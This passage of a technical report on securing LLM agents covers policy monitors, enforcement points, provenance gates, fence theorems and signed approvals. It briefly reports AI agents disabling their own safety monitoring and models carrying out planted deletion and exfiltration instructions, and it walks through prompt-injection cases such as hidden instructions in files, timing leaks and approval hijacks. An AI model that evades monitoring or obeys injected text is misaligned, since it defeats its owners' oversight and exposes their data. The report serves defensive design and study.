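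Two of Schneider's monitors running together enforce both policies, and forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. But removing a tool can break Dongol's relative security, which compares an agent with a reference agent that never obeys injections. Take an agent whose owner has asked it to send a report to someone who is also an attacker. An injection that leaks the same report through a web request reveals nothing new, so the agent is relatively secure. If the designer removes the sending tool but leaves web requests available, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the injected request becomes a violation even though the attacker still learns only the report. A designer who relies on this definition therefore has to check the whole set of tools again after each change.

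### Rules over sequences of actions

A monitor can catch many harmful combinations of actions if it records earlier ones. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state at the first read and blocks all messages from then on. This is still a safety property, because it forbids a specific sequence of events.

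*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for writing and enforcing rules of this kind. Under one rule, a shop's customer-service agent can retrieve an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of the agent's calls, their results and relevant data from the shop's systems. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether the rules still hold. If they don't, the model has to generate a different call.

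Checking some rules requires information that is in neither the proposed call nor the earlier ones. The shop sends refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its system prompt contained the rule. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund.

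On a benchmark of shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This increase is plausible because a refusal can steer the model towards a step it had skipped, such as identifying the customer. The 100% figures measure compliance with the rules the developers wrote, so they provide little evidence about harm that those rules don't cover.

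Agenra, another policy language, adds limits on how often an agent may act and where each argument must come from. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The policy allows one email. Its body must come from the function that removes private fields, and its address must come from a designated directory. The system refuses the raw report, a different address, and public text from any other source. It also refuses a second attempt if the first returns an error, because the email may have been sent anyway.

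The example also shows how easily a policy can omit a necessary rule. Without the rule about the body's source, the agent could send Alice any public text. Even with it, an attacker could get a different record through the same function and use up the only permitted email. Shivakumar and colleagues prevent this with another rule, which requires the function's input to come from the step that reads the report. They acknowledge that the monitor can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the policy.

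Limits on use make policies harder to change safely. Suppose a policy permits one deletion of file B and then, as a second entry, one deletion of file A. The system uses the first entry that matches. An agent can delete A and then B. Now the designer widens the first entry to cover either file:

| Calls in order | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | A uses the wider entry, so the system refuses B |
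| Delete A, then A again | The system refuses the second deletion | Both allowed |

The change added a permission, but it broke a legitimate task and allowed something the old policy forbade. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker, with computer-verified proofs, that tests whether a change preserves every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. On 51 changes they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. A change that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

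A limit also doesn't determine which action uses it up. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent with access to its owner's calendar and a password reset code is allowed to send only one message. It reads an email that contains a meeting request and an instruction to send the code. The agent sends the injected message with the code first, so the system blocks the reply the owner wanted. The limit would block every injected message if the agent sent its planned message before reading anything untrusted, but the agent can't do that when the planned message is a reply to the email.

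### Threats that depend on intent

Even a record of every earlier action may not show why an agent is acting. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) divides dangerous actions into two classes. Lexical threats contain a recognisable sign of danger, such as a command that deletes the whole disk. Semantic threats look the same as legitimate actions but differ in destination, content or scope. For example, an engineer might print a stored password to fix a fault, and a thief might run the same command to steal it. Yang argues that fixed rules can't separate the two, because a rule precise enough to block the attack must also block the identical legitimate action.

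To test this, Yang added hand-written rules for cloud services to an existing set and measured the effect on new examples. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy in the mainly semantic categories stayed the same, at 29% for threats to databases and 50% for compromised software packages. Language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same collection, with almost no false blocks.

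These results are good evidence against lists of known dangerous patterns, such as Yang's rules. A closed set blocks anything not on its list, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. If a command can be used for both repair and theft, the system can leave it off the list or require the owner's approval each time. This answers Yang's objection on security, but Yang is still right about usefulness, because the engineer with a legitimate reason to use the command also has to wait or do without.

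The argument also depends on what information a rule can use. A rule can distinguish two uploads that use the same command by comparing their destinations with a list, and provenance labels can show whether a stranger supplied the address. A sequence rule could let an agent print the stored password but block all outgoing messages afterwards, which would make theft harder without judging intent. Yang's model judges can use more of the meaning, but they were still wrong about one time in six or seven. Those tests used curated examples, so they don't show how the judges would perform against an attacker who writes text to mislead them.

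Fixed rules can't identify every attack. An attacker might send private data to a service that the owner uses and has put on the list or, as in Leong's test of an external monitor, induce the agent to make a deletion it has permission to make. If the kind, arguments and history all match those of a legitimate action, a rule can't tell the two apart, and the system needs other evidence that the owner wants this particular upload or deletion.

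## An enforcement point the model cannot reach

A list of permitted actions protects the owner only if software applies it where a misled model cannot interfere. The model might alter the check, go around it or supply the facts on which it decides. The usual places for a check compare as follows:

| Enforcement point | Could the model alter the check? | Could it go around the check? | Which facts come from the model? |
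|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It doesn't need to, because it can ignore the rule | Yes | All of them |
| Code in the agent's own process | Yes, if the agent can write to its settings or program files | Yes, through any tool the code doesn't cover | The tool's name and arguments |
| Tool gateway | Not if the agent has no access to the gateway's policy | Yes, if the agent can reach the service directly | The tool's name and arguments |
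| Operating-system sandbox | Only by breaking out of the sandbox | Yes, through any process that acts for it outside the sandbox | Few, because the system sees the actual file or connection |
| Service that holds the credentials or data | Not unless the agent administers the service | Yes, if the agent holds another valid credential | The request and any stated purpose |

### Five places for a check

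A rule in the system prompt is an in-loop control and guarantees nothing. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, wrote in guidance from September 2026 that "the model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* gives their example of an agent whose prompt tells it to show users only the records they may see. They would instead limit the database query to the user's own permissions. The other records then never reach the model, so no attack on the model can extract them.

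Many agents run checks in the same program that runs the model loop. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that three command-line agents checked file paths in one tool but not another, so an agent could complete a write through the shell after the file tool had refused it. Settings that the agent can change are another weakness. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which a comment in a source file instructed the agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Agents can also weaken safeguards without an attacker. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal safety monitoring.

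A tool gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls, checks them and passes on the permitted ones. AWS offers one that checks authorisation for every call it receives. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that if an operation never reaches the enforcement point, no decision is made about it, so even a policy of refusing by default doesn't apply. A designer therefore has to find every path from the agent to an effect and either route it through the gateway or block it.

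The program that carries out an action can refuse anything the gateway hasn't approved. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway that signs a permit for one exact action and an executor that requires the permit. In Fatmi's test on a single computer, 10,000 attempts to call the tool directly all failed, as did 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different action. The median decision took about 2 milliseconds. However, Fatmi reports that about 0.07% of attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permit, and attributes these to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can run without a valid permit.

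A sandbox works at a lower level. *ClawLess* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Even a script the model has just written has to make these calls, so the sandbox can limit code that no list of tools could describe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates this placement as semantically weak because system calls reveal little about what their effects mean. For example, a sandbox can detect an encrypted connection to a mail server but cannot identify who will receive the email.

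The last place to enforce a limit is the service that holds the credentials or the data. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes a broker with two parts. One decides whether to grant access but holds no credentials, and the other holds the credentials but acts only on signed decisions. An agent that needs to read a server's performance data would get a token that allows only that and expires after 60 seconds. An attacker who took over the agent in that minute could not use the token to reach its database or messaging accounts.

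The broker still relies on the agent to describe the task for which it needs access. Hartman's design verifies the agent's identity cryptographically, but a misled agent can identify itself truthfully and give a plausible reason for a harmful request. Limits on the scope and duration of access reduce the damage in that case, and the broker also requires a person's approval for the riskiest operations.

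### Boundaries in current products

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main agent products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on a server, with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, in a sandbox that allows writes only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user shares. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token for each session.

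In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic notes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. The original version of Cowork, which ran the model loop inside a virtual machine, had no component that could make such exceptions. Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond when the machine failed to start, but the code Claude runs stays inside.

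Even a sandbox that works as intended can let data out. Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to run. An outside report showed how a malicious file in the shared folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The upload went through because the check covered only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there. Similarly, including a general shell command in a closed action set allows everything that command can do.

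Anthropic's servers could not easily detect the upload, because a request from Cowork looked the same as a request from any other program. The company therefore added a check inside the virtual machine, where the check could identify that machine's session token and reject requests with any other key. A check inside the machine is more exposed to the agent than one outside it. Anthropic enforces only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms from outside the virtual machine's operating system, where they would still work if an agent took full control of that system.

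No single place has both the best protection and the best information, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends several layers. Software near the model removes irrelevant tools, a wrapper around each tool validates its arguments, a gateway applies the policy, a sandbox limits effects on the computer, and the service confirms the final operation. Layers help only if a mistake in one doesn't disable another. In the system that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes, when the guard in front of the tools approves a web request that the sandbox would block, the runtime makes the request outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't stop a request that the guard wrongly approves.

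Rittenhouse and Johnson consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents. They want a policy engine to judge each call by what it touches and what could go wrong, and they want backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. AWS's *Agentic security* adds that every agent should have its own identity and temporary, narrowly scoped credentials.

Existing services don't always make it easy to put enforcement out of the model's reach. AWS explains that the permissions of an agent's role on its platform apply to everything the agent does. The agent's code can request separate temporary credentials for each tool, with fewer permissions than the role has. This limits a misled model only if the model can't still use the original role, for instance by running a shell command in the same process.

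### Maloyan and Namiot's gate

A gateway or sandbox that permits scheduled jobs would also permit the health-check job, because an ordinary job request doesn't show that the address came from a stranger. The gate that Maloyan and Namiot designed also checks provenance labels. Its ten hooks are pieces of code at the points where the runtime must record or check tags, and the model cannot edit that code.

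Five of these are update hooks, which record labels and never refuse anything. They run when a message arrives, when the agent writes or recalls a memory, and when it creates, changes or loads a skill. The other five are decision hooks, which run just before an action takes effect. One examines each tool call the model constructs. The others cover shell commands, file writes, changes to scheduled jobs, and outgoing messages or network requests. Maloyan and Namiot assign every kind of action in the closed set to exactly one decision hook, so a reviewer can check the list for any kind without a hook.

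For a proposed action α, the decision hook applies this rule:

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π(α) ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

C is the closed action set, Π(α) is the set of all sources that contributed to the action, and T is the set of sources the owner trusts. The condition wf(α) holds if the runtime can list everything that contributed to the action and each item has a source. The condition attest(α) holds if a trusted party has approved this exact action and the approval is still valid. The gate therefore allows an action only if its kind is in C, its history is complete, and either all its sources are trusted or a trusted party has approved it.

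The health-check job meets the first two conditions, since creating a scheduled job is on the list and the runtime has labels for everything in the context. Its source set is {e, o}, and e, the stranger's email, is not in T. Nobody approved this exact job, so attest(α) is also false and the gate blocks it. The gate also reports the untrusted source, which OpenClaw's tool call doesn't show.

OpenClaw already requires its owner's approval for some shell commands, but that feature doesn't cover scheduled jobs or check where the data in a command came from. Maloyan and Namiot would put their check after OpenClaw fills in a job's default settings and before it submits the job to the scheduler. An earlier check could approve one version of the job while the scheduler received another.

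### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Maloyan and Namiot prove a theorem about every action that the gate lets through. Either all the action's sources are trusted, or a trusted party approved exactly that action, and the approval had not expired and nobody had used it before. The theorem holds whatever the model outputs, provided that seven assumptions are true:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Support so far |
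|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Every read or write of data that the model may see passes a hook | Tested in part |
| Causes | The runtime lists everything that contributed to an action, or the gate refuses it | Tested in part |
| Tags | Source tags come from the authenticated channel, and the model can't edit them | Checks on OpenClaw's source code only |
| Approval channel | Approvals arrive only through protected hardware that the model can't write to | Left to deployment |
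| Authentic approvals | The runtime itself verifies who issued each approval | Left to deployment |
| Single use | A permanent record prevents anyone from using an approval twice | Left to deployment |
| Digest | Nobody can find two different actions with the same digest | Left to deployment |

Thirteen of the partial tests confirm only that the lines of OpenClaw's code on which the argument depends are where Maloyan and Namiot say they are. Three others, the runs with stand-ins for the scheduling code, use only five of the ten hooks. None of these tests can show that every path through a working installation reaches a hook.

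*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* is a design paper. Nobody has deployed its gate in OpenClaw or measured how many attacks it stops. Maloyan and Namiot have published a plan to test it, with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence and an attacker who adapts to the gate. OpenClaw's maintainers had already declined a similar proposal from a contributor because it lacked empirical evidence.

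### When the check takes effect

A check that the model can't reach may still act too late. Dongol studies this with a fence, a rule that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Let H be the set of tools that the agent currently holds and R the set that the fence withdraws. The monitor then follows two rules:

- After an untrusted read, H becomes H \ R, which is H without the tools in R.
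- It allows a call to tool t ⇔ t ∈ H.

Dongol's fence theorem applies if R includes every tool that an injection can call and nothing restores those tools. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan is and whatever injected text the model follows. The model can follow that text at any time, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. The theorem also requires each injection to be a single tool call, and it assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

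The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of a reference agent that never obeys injections. The model can't obey an injection before reading it, and as soon as the model reads it, the monitor withdraws the tools the injection could call. The injected call therefore fails, with no effect that the attacker can see and no change to the monitor. The reference agent waits while this happens, and then both agents take the next step of the same plan. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both.

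This argument fails if, even briefly, the model has read the attacker's text and still holds the tool. Dongol illustrates this with three plans that contain the same steps in different orders:

| Plan | Order of the steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the sending tool | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, withdraw the sending tool, read a secret | Data already in the agent's memory |
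| Early fence | Withdraw the sending tool, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

The middle fence removes the tool before the secret arrives, but this doesn't prevent every leak. The agent may have private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email. Dongol compares this with attacks on processors that run instructions ahead of time. There, a barrier just before the vulnerable instruction is enough because the attacker exploits code already in the program. But an injection adds its own leaking call, which can come at any point after the model reads the injection.

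An agent that serves one request after another needs to regain its tools. If the owner's next request restores the sending tool while the previous email is still in the context, the same leak can happen again. Dongol proves that the monitor can safely restore tools at the start of a new session, provided that the session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text and the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. Long-term memory that carries untrusted text into the new session would break the first condition.

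The runtime also has to do things in the right order. It may add untrusted text to the context only after the monitor has allowed the read, and if the model requests several tools at once, the monitor has to decide on them one at a time. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran code before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code read the file and ran the command at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed the order so that Claude Code asks first.

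The original fence theorem covers only leaks, but Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* extends it to what an attacker can make an agent do. An agent passes the new test if the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could also do everything the attacker can make the agent do. For example, an owner might ask an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. If the email makes the agent pay twice, the agent fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent do that. If an instruction in the email changes the payee to the attacker, the agent passes, because an invoice naming the attacker would have had the same effect on the reference agent.

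By the same reasoning, an agent that creates the health-check job would pass. An agent that ignored every injected instruction would still take the address from the email, because the owner referred to it. For such cases, Dongol proposes fixing the plan, since the reference agent already has the weakness. Maloyan and Namiot's gate refuses the job without a change to the plan, because it checks where the address came from, whether or not the model obeyed an injected instruction.

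### Leong's sandbox evaluation

Leong tested a working monitor with models in the loop that could delete real files. An admission check lets a memory record into the context only if the record has a valid authentication tag, is recent and has not been used before. A deletion check allows a deletion only if the runtime holds a token for the relevant folder, which it identifies from the path in the model's tool call. The runtime issues the tokens before it calls the model and never shows them to the model. Leong compared the files before and after each trial instead of relying on the monitor's log.

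The evaluation ran nine scenarios 50 times each on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 1,350 trials. Five scenarios used a record that was forged, altered, out of date, replayed or unsigned. The admission check rejected all 750 of these records before the runtime called a model.

In another 150 trials, a validly signed record from a tool contained an instruction to delete files, but the runtime held no token. The models attempted 123 deletions, and the monitor refused every one. Leong then repeated the scenario with a token for one temporary folder:

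| Target of the planted instruction | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A path outside the folder | 36 | The monitor refused all 28 attempts that named such a path |
| A path that starts in the folder and climbs out of it | 36 | The monitor refused all 21 attempts |
| A link in the folder that leads outside it | 36 | The monitor refused all 34 attempts |
| A path inside the folder | 42 | The agent deleted files in 31 trials |

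The agent therefore made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and none succeeded. The 34 attempts through a link would have passed a simpler check that compares the text of the path with the name of the permitted folder, because the link itself is in that folder. Leong calculated that this simpler check would have led to a deletion outside the folder in 28 of the 36 trials. The monitor refused all 34 because it followed each link to its real destination before deciding. Anthropic warns of the same problem in Cowork, where a link in a shared folder could otherwise lead out of it.

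Leong calls this a test of functional correctness, a check of whether the software does what its specification requires. It doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The admission check gives the same answer to every bad record of the same kind, so hundreds of repetitions add little evidence beyond the first few. For the 83 deletion attempts, a standard calculation puts the failure rate below 3.5% with 95% confidence. But that calculation treats the attempts as independent, and they all came from sixteen planted texts and three models.

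The test is valuable because models wrote the paths, and some of those paths would have defeated a check that seemed reasonable. Such testing can also find plain mistakes. In a separate set of attacks, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the check for recent records because its age was negative. Leong fixed this flaw, which would have helped only an attacker who could already sign records. Only 33 of the 473 attacks in that set reached the monitor's code.

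A correctness test also covers only the routes and faults it includes. The agent's file-listing tool passed the model's path to the operating system without checking the folder. Leong didn't test stolen signing keys, or an attacker who changes a file between the check and the deletion. Signed memory records don't stop false tool outputs, which reach the context by another route unless the designer adds an admission check there too.

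The monitor worked as specified even in the 31 trials where the agent deleted files inside the permitted folder, because the token permitted those deletions. The number of such trials rose to 36 of 42 when Leong raised the output limit, which had cut off some of Claude's tool calls. A fixed rule can't identify a permitted action that the owner doesn't want. A token for a smaller folder would have put fewer files at risk, but the monitor would still have needed the owner's approval of each deletion to tell which ones were wanted.

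## Attestation of a single action

The token in Leong's test covered a whole folder, but an action attestation would cover only one exact action, such as deleting one named file.

Security engineers also use "attestation" for evidence about the state of a machine and for receipts that a system signs after an action. Neither gives an agent permission to act.

### Machine evidence, receipts and permission

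The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for evidence about machines. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, such as signed measurements of its firmware and operating system. A verifier compares the evidence with known good values, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. For example, a bank's server might refuse to transact with a machine that fails the comparison.

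Such evidence could show an owner that nobody has altered the agent's runtime. It would not have stopped the health-check job, because OpenClaw created that job by running its normal code.

Receipts record what an agent has already done. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, puts a layer of software between an agent and its tools that produces a signed receipt for every call:

receipt = (identifier, tool, hash of the arguments, hash of the result, time, signature)

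The receipt includes a hash of the result, so it can't be created until the tool has run. Small auditing models read the receipts and raise an alarm if the agent departs from its instructions. In 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simple log monitoring. Containing the violation took another six to nine seconds, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. That may be fast enough to interrupt a long task, but not to stop an email from being sent. Separately from the receipts, Gupta's design prevents some actions by rejecting calls to tools that the agent has not declared.

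*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) points out another weakness of signed records. The signature shows which key wrote the record but not what state the machine was in. If someone replaces the agent's model with a cheaper one or turns off a safety filter, the records still carry valid signatures. Sokolov therefore ties each record to evidence about the machine, so that changing the recorded outcome later makes the evidence fail verification. This would help an investigator, but the record still describes an action that has already happened.

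An action attestation comes before the action, and the system refuses the action without it.

### The parts of a grant

Maloyan and Namiot specify such an approval in detail and call it a grant. Their gate requires one whenever an action has an untrusted source.

The runtime first converts the proposed action to canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it. A model may write the same request in different ways by reordering the fields, leaving out a default setting or using another name for an option. The runtime fills in the defaults, replaces alternative names with standard ones, checks the format and puts the fields in a fixed order. Requests with the same meaning then become identical data, and the owner approves the version that the tool will receive.

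The runtime next computes a digest of the action:

digest = H(kind, inputs, arguments, target, device)

H is a hash function (SHA-256 in Maloyan and Namiot's software). For the health-check job, the kind is the creation of a scheduled job, the arguments include the daily schedule, and the target is the address that will receive the reports. The inputs are a sorted list of identifiers for everything that contributed to the action, including the note about the email. The last field identifies the person and device the agent is acting for.

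Using a digest is secure only if nobody can find two actions with the same one. Otherwise, an attacker could get the owner to approve a harmless action and then run a harmful one under the same approval. Nobody has a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

Including the inputs in the digest prevents an approval from covering an identical action that arose from different inputs. It also makes approvals easy to invalidate. If the agent reads another email while the owner is deciding and then proposes the same action again, the longer list of inputs changes the digest, and an approval of the first proposal doesn't match the second. A runtime can avoid this by holding the original proposal until the owner replies.

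A grant combines the digest with three other fields:

grant = (digest, nonce, expiry, issuer)

The nonce is a random number that makes the grant usable only once. When the gate allows an action, the runtime adds the nonce to a permanent list, which has to survive a restart, and refuses any later use of it. Without the nonce, one approval would permit the same action repeatedly until the approval expired. The runtime also has to handle simultaneous requests one at a time, or two copies of a payment could both pass before it recorded either.

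Maloyan and Namiot's runtime records the nonce before it carries out the action. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the owner has to approve the action again, even though it was never carried out. Recording the nonce afterwards would avoid this, but a crash between the steps could then let a payment go through twice.

A nonce gives no protection if the software never checks it. Sokolov found this mistake in Project Veraison, community-maintained software that verifies evidence about machines. Two of its schemes did not compare the nonce in the evidence with the current session's nonce, so old evidence still passed. Sokolov corrected one and tested it with an emulated security chip. The corrected verifier accepted evidence in the session it was produced for and rejected the same evidence in a later session. A gate that checks grants could easily contain the same mistake.

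The expiry time limits how long an unused grant remains valid. The issuer is the party that approved the action, and the owner must have marked it as trusted for the device. The runtime identifies the issuer by verifying a signature, because anyone can type the owner's name into a field. The signature must cover the digest, the nonce, and the expiry, or someone could attach a new nonce to an old approval.

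Finally, grants reach the runtime only through a protected channel that the model cannot write to. An owner might, for example, approve actions in an app on a phone that keeps its signing key in secure hardware. Evidence about machines is useful here, because it lets the runtime check that the approving device is genuine. With all these parts in place, the condition attest(α) in the gate's rule has a precise meaning:

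attest(α) ⇔ some grant has the digest of α, has not expired, comes from a trusted issuer for α's device and has an unused nonce

### The health-check job with a grant

Suppose the address in the health-check email belongs to a monitoring company the owner uses. The gate still blocks the job at first because the owner has not marked the sender as trusted. The runtime sends the full details of the job to the owner's phone, the owner approves them, and the gate allows the job.

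Suppose that after the owner approves the job, another email misleads the model into submitting it with an attacker's address. The new target changes the digest, so no grant matches and the gate refuses the job. A difference of one character in the address would have the same result.

The software that runs the tool should make this comparison as late as possible. In *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, Das (2026) proposes that it recompute the digest of the arguments immediately before the call, so that no other program can change them after the check. An approval for a refund of 12.00 would then fail if the call were for 1,200.00. Das also ties each approval to one executor and to the current version of the policy, so an approval stops working when the policy changes. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and it reports no tests.

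The attacker might instead try to reuse the grant by having the model submit the approved job a second time. The gate refuses even if the digest matches, because the nonce is already on the list. Maloyan and Namiot's tests of the gate include this case. But the single-use rule applies only to creating the job. Once the job exists, the scheduler sends a report every day, so the owner's one approval covers an unlimited number of reports.

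The model might write "the owner has approved this job" in its output, perhaps because an email contained that sentence. This has no effect, because the gate checks only for a valid grant and does not interpret the model's prose. The model could also produce a correctly formatted grant with the correct digest, since the digest is not secret, but that grant would lack a valid signature and would not have come through the protected channel.

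### Labels and attestations compared

A gate can use both provenance labels and attestations, but they record different things:

| | Provenance label | Action attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The sources that contributed to a piece of data | A party's approval of one exact action |
| Who issues it | The runtime, when the data arrives | The owner or another authorised party |
| Whether it is inherited | Yes, by everything computed from the data | No, another action needs its own approval |
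| How long it lasts | As long as the data, including in long-term memory | Until someone uses it or it expires |
| How it fails | The runtime loses a source, or blocks harmless actions because it records too many | The approver agrees to something harmful, or an attacker gains control of the key or channel |

An untrusted label spreads and makes the gate refuse more actions, while an attestation allows one action the gate would otherwise refuse and then stops working.

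Maloyan and Namiot's rule requires either a valid grant or only trusted sources, so an attestation can permit an action with untrusted inputs without declaring those inputs trustworthy. After the owner approves the monitoring company's job, the email keeps its untrusted tag, and so does the note the agent made from it. If the same email also suggests sending the company a copy of the owner's system logs, that action needs another approval.

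Endorsement, unlike attestation, changes the label. When Prudentia's owner endorses a to-do email, every task in it can go ahead, including any that an attacker added. With attestations, the owner would have to approve each task separately, so an attacker's task couldn't go ahead without its own approval.

Approving the health-check job also requires the owner to know less than endorsing the email does, because the owner has to judge only that job, not whether everything in the email is a sound basis for later actions. The owner still has to know whose address the job involves, but might recognise it from an old invoice and approve the job without having any opinion about the email.

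### Approving a tool and approving a call

Many agents ask for much broader approval. In OpenClaw's baseline settings, the owner confirms each tool the first time the agent uses it. Das objects that this consent doesn't cover the tool's arguments, so an owner who agrees to let an agent send email has not agreed to any particular message.

Dongol shows how approval can fail even when it covers only one use of a tool. An agent repeatedly reads an email and sends a reply that its owner, Alice, has approved. Its memory also contains private data that the plan never sends. In the Tool Approval version, Alice's approval permits the next call to the sending tool, whatever the message says.

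An attacker sends an email that says "send the private data". The model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it. The monitor finds an unused approval for the sending tool and allows the call, so the attacker receives the data. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply. Limiting each approval to one use doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's message can go first.

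In the Call Approval version, the monitor stores the exact arguments that Alice approved and allows only a call that matches them. The injected call now succeeds only if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply:

| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data equals the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The injected call | The monitor denies it | The monitor allows it, and it sends the reply |
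| The planned call | It sends the reply | The monitor denies it, because the approval is used up |
| What the attacker receives | The reply | The reply, one step earlier |

Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. In every run, each reply that Alice approves eventually goes out once, and the agent sends nothing else. As in the fence theorem, the reference agent waits whenever the monitor denies an injected call. If an injected copy of the approved reply goes out early, the proof matches it with the reference agent sending that reply. The reference agent then waits while the monitor denies the redundant call.

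The result has three conditions. Every injected instruction has to be a call to the sending tool, since the monitor in this example checks no other kind of call. The model also can't keep following injected instructions forever, or it would never return to the plan and send the reply. The times at which the model follows them can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step.

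In the last row of the table, an attacker who can measure when the approved reply arrives can still learn whether the private data equals that reply. A secret will rarely match an ordinary email, but the timing can also reveal other information. In Dongol's model, an injected call may compute its arguments from anything in the agent's memory, including the secret and the approved reply. An injection could therefore make the model send the approved reply if the first bit of the secret is 0, and some other text if it is 1. The attacker would receive the approved reply in both cases, but its timing would reveal the bit.

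Each approved reply could reveal another bit this way. Network delays would make the timing harder to measure, and a runtime could prevent the measurement by sending approved messages only at fixed times. Even with the timing leak, approving the exact call is much better than approving the tool, which let the attacker get all the private data in one message.

### Independent parties and preconditions

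An owner may be the right person to decide whether a job should run but often cannot tell whether it is safe. A manager who approves the release of new software, for example, may not know whether it has passed its tests. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that independent parties certify such facts before an agent acts, and calls this institutional attestation. The idea comes from how institutions already control powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a verified patient record, but nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning.

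In this design, the agent has no power to carry out the restricted action itself. It acts as a courier between a central hub and the parties that certify the facts:

1. The agent tells the hub which action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the certificates it needs.
2. The agent collects a certificate from each party. Each one contains the identifier, the certified facts, an expiry time and a signature.
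3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and refuses if any certificate is missing. It then applies a fixed policy to the certified facts.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow token for it. Either way, the hub records its decision in a log that reveals any later change.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent would need certificates from a testing service, a code review service and a security scanner to release software. The policy requires that all tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approve the code, and that the scan finds no serious flaws. A misled model can't forge these certificates, because each service signs with its own key. It also can't reuse a certificate from an earlier request, because the identifier wouldn't match the new one.

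A successful action also produces a signed receipt, which a later action can require. In one example, a patient who has transferred from another clinic can receive a drug only if the agent presents a receipt for the release of the patient's medical records. Like Gupta's receipts, this receipt describes a past action, but it is also a condition for a new one.

The random identifier ties a certificate to a request, which is weaker than tying it to the action with a digest. In the published example, the testing service's certificate contains the identifier, the test result and the coverage, but nothing that identifies the software version. The certificate that clears a prescription of drug interactions identifies neither the drug nor the patient. The design is safe only if the hub ties the identifier to one version or prescription and every service checks that same version or prescription. Otherwise,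 an agent could have one version tested and release another. Including a digest of the full action in every certificate would prevent this.

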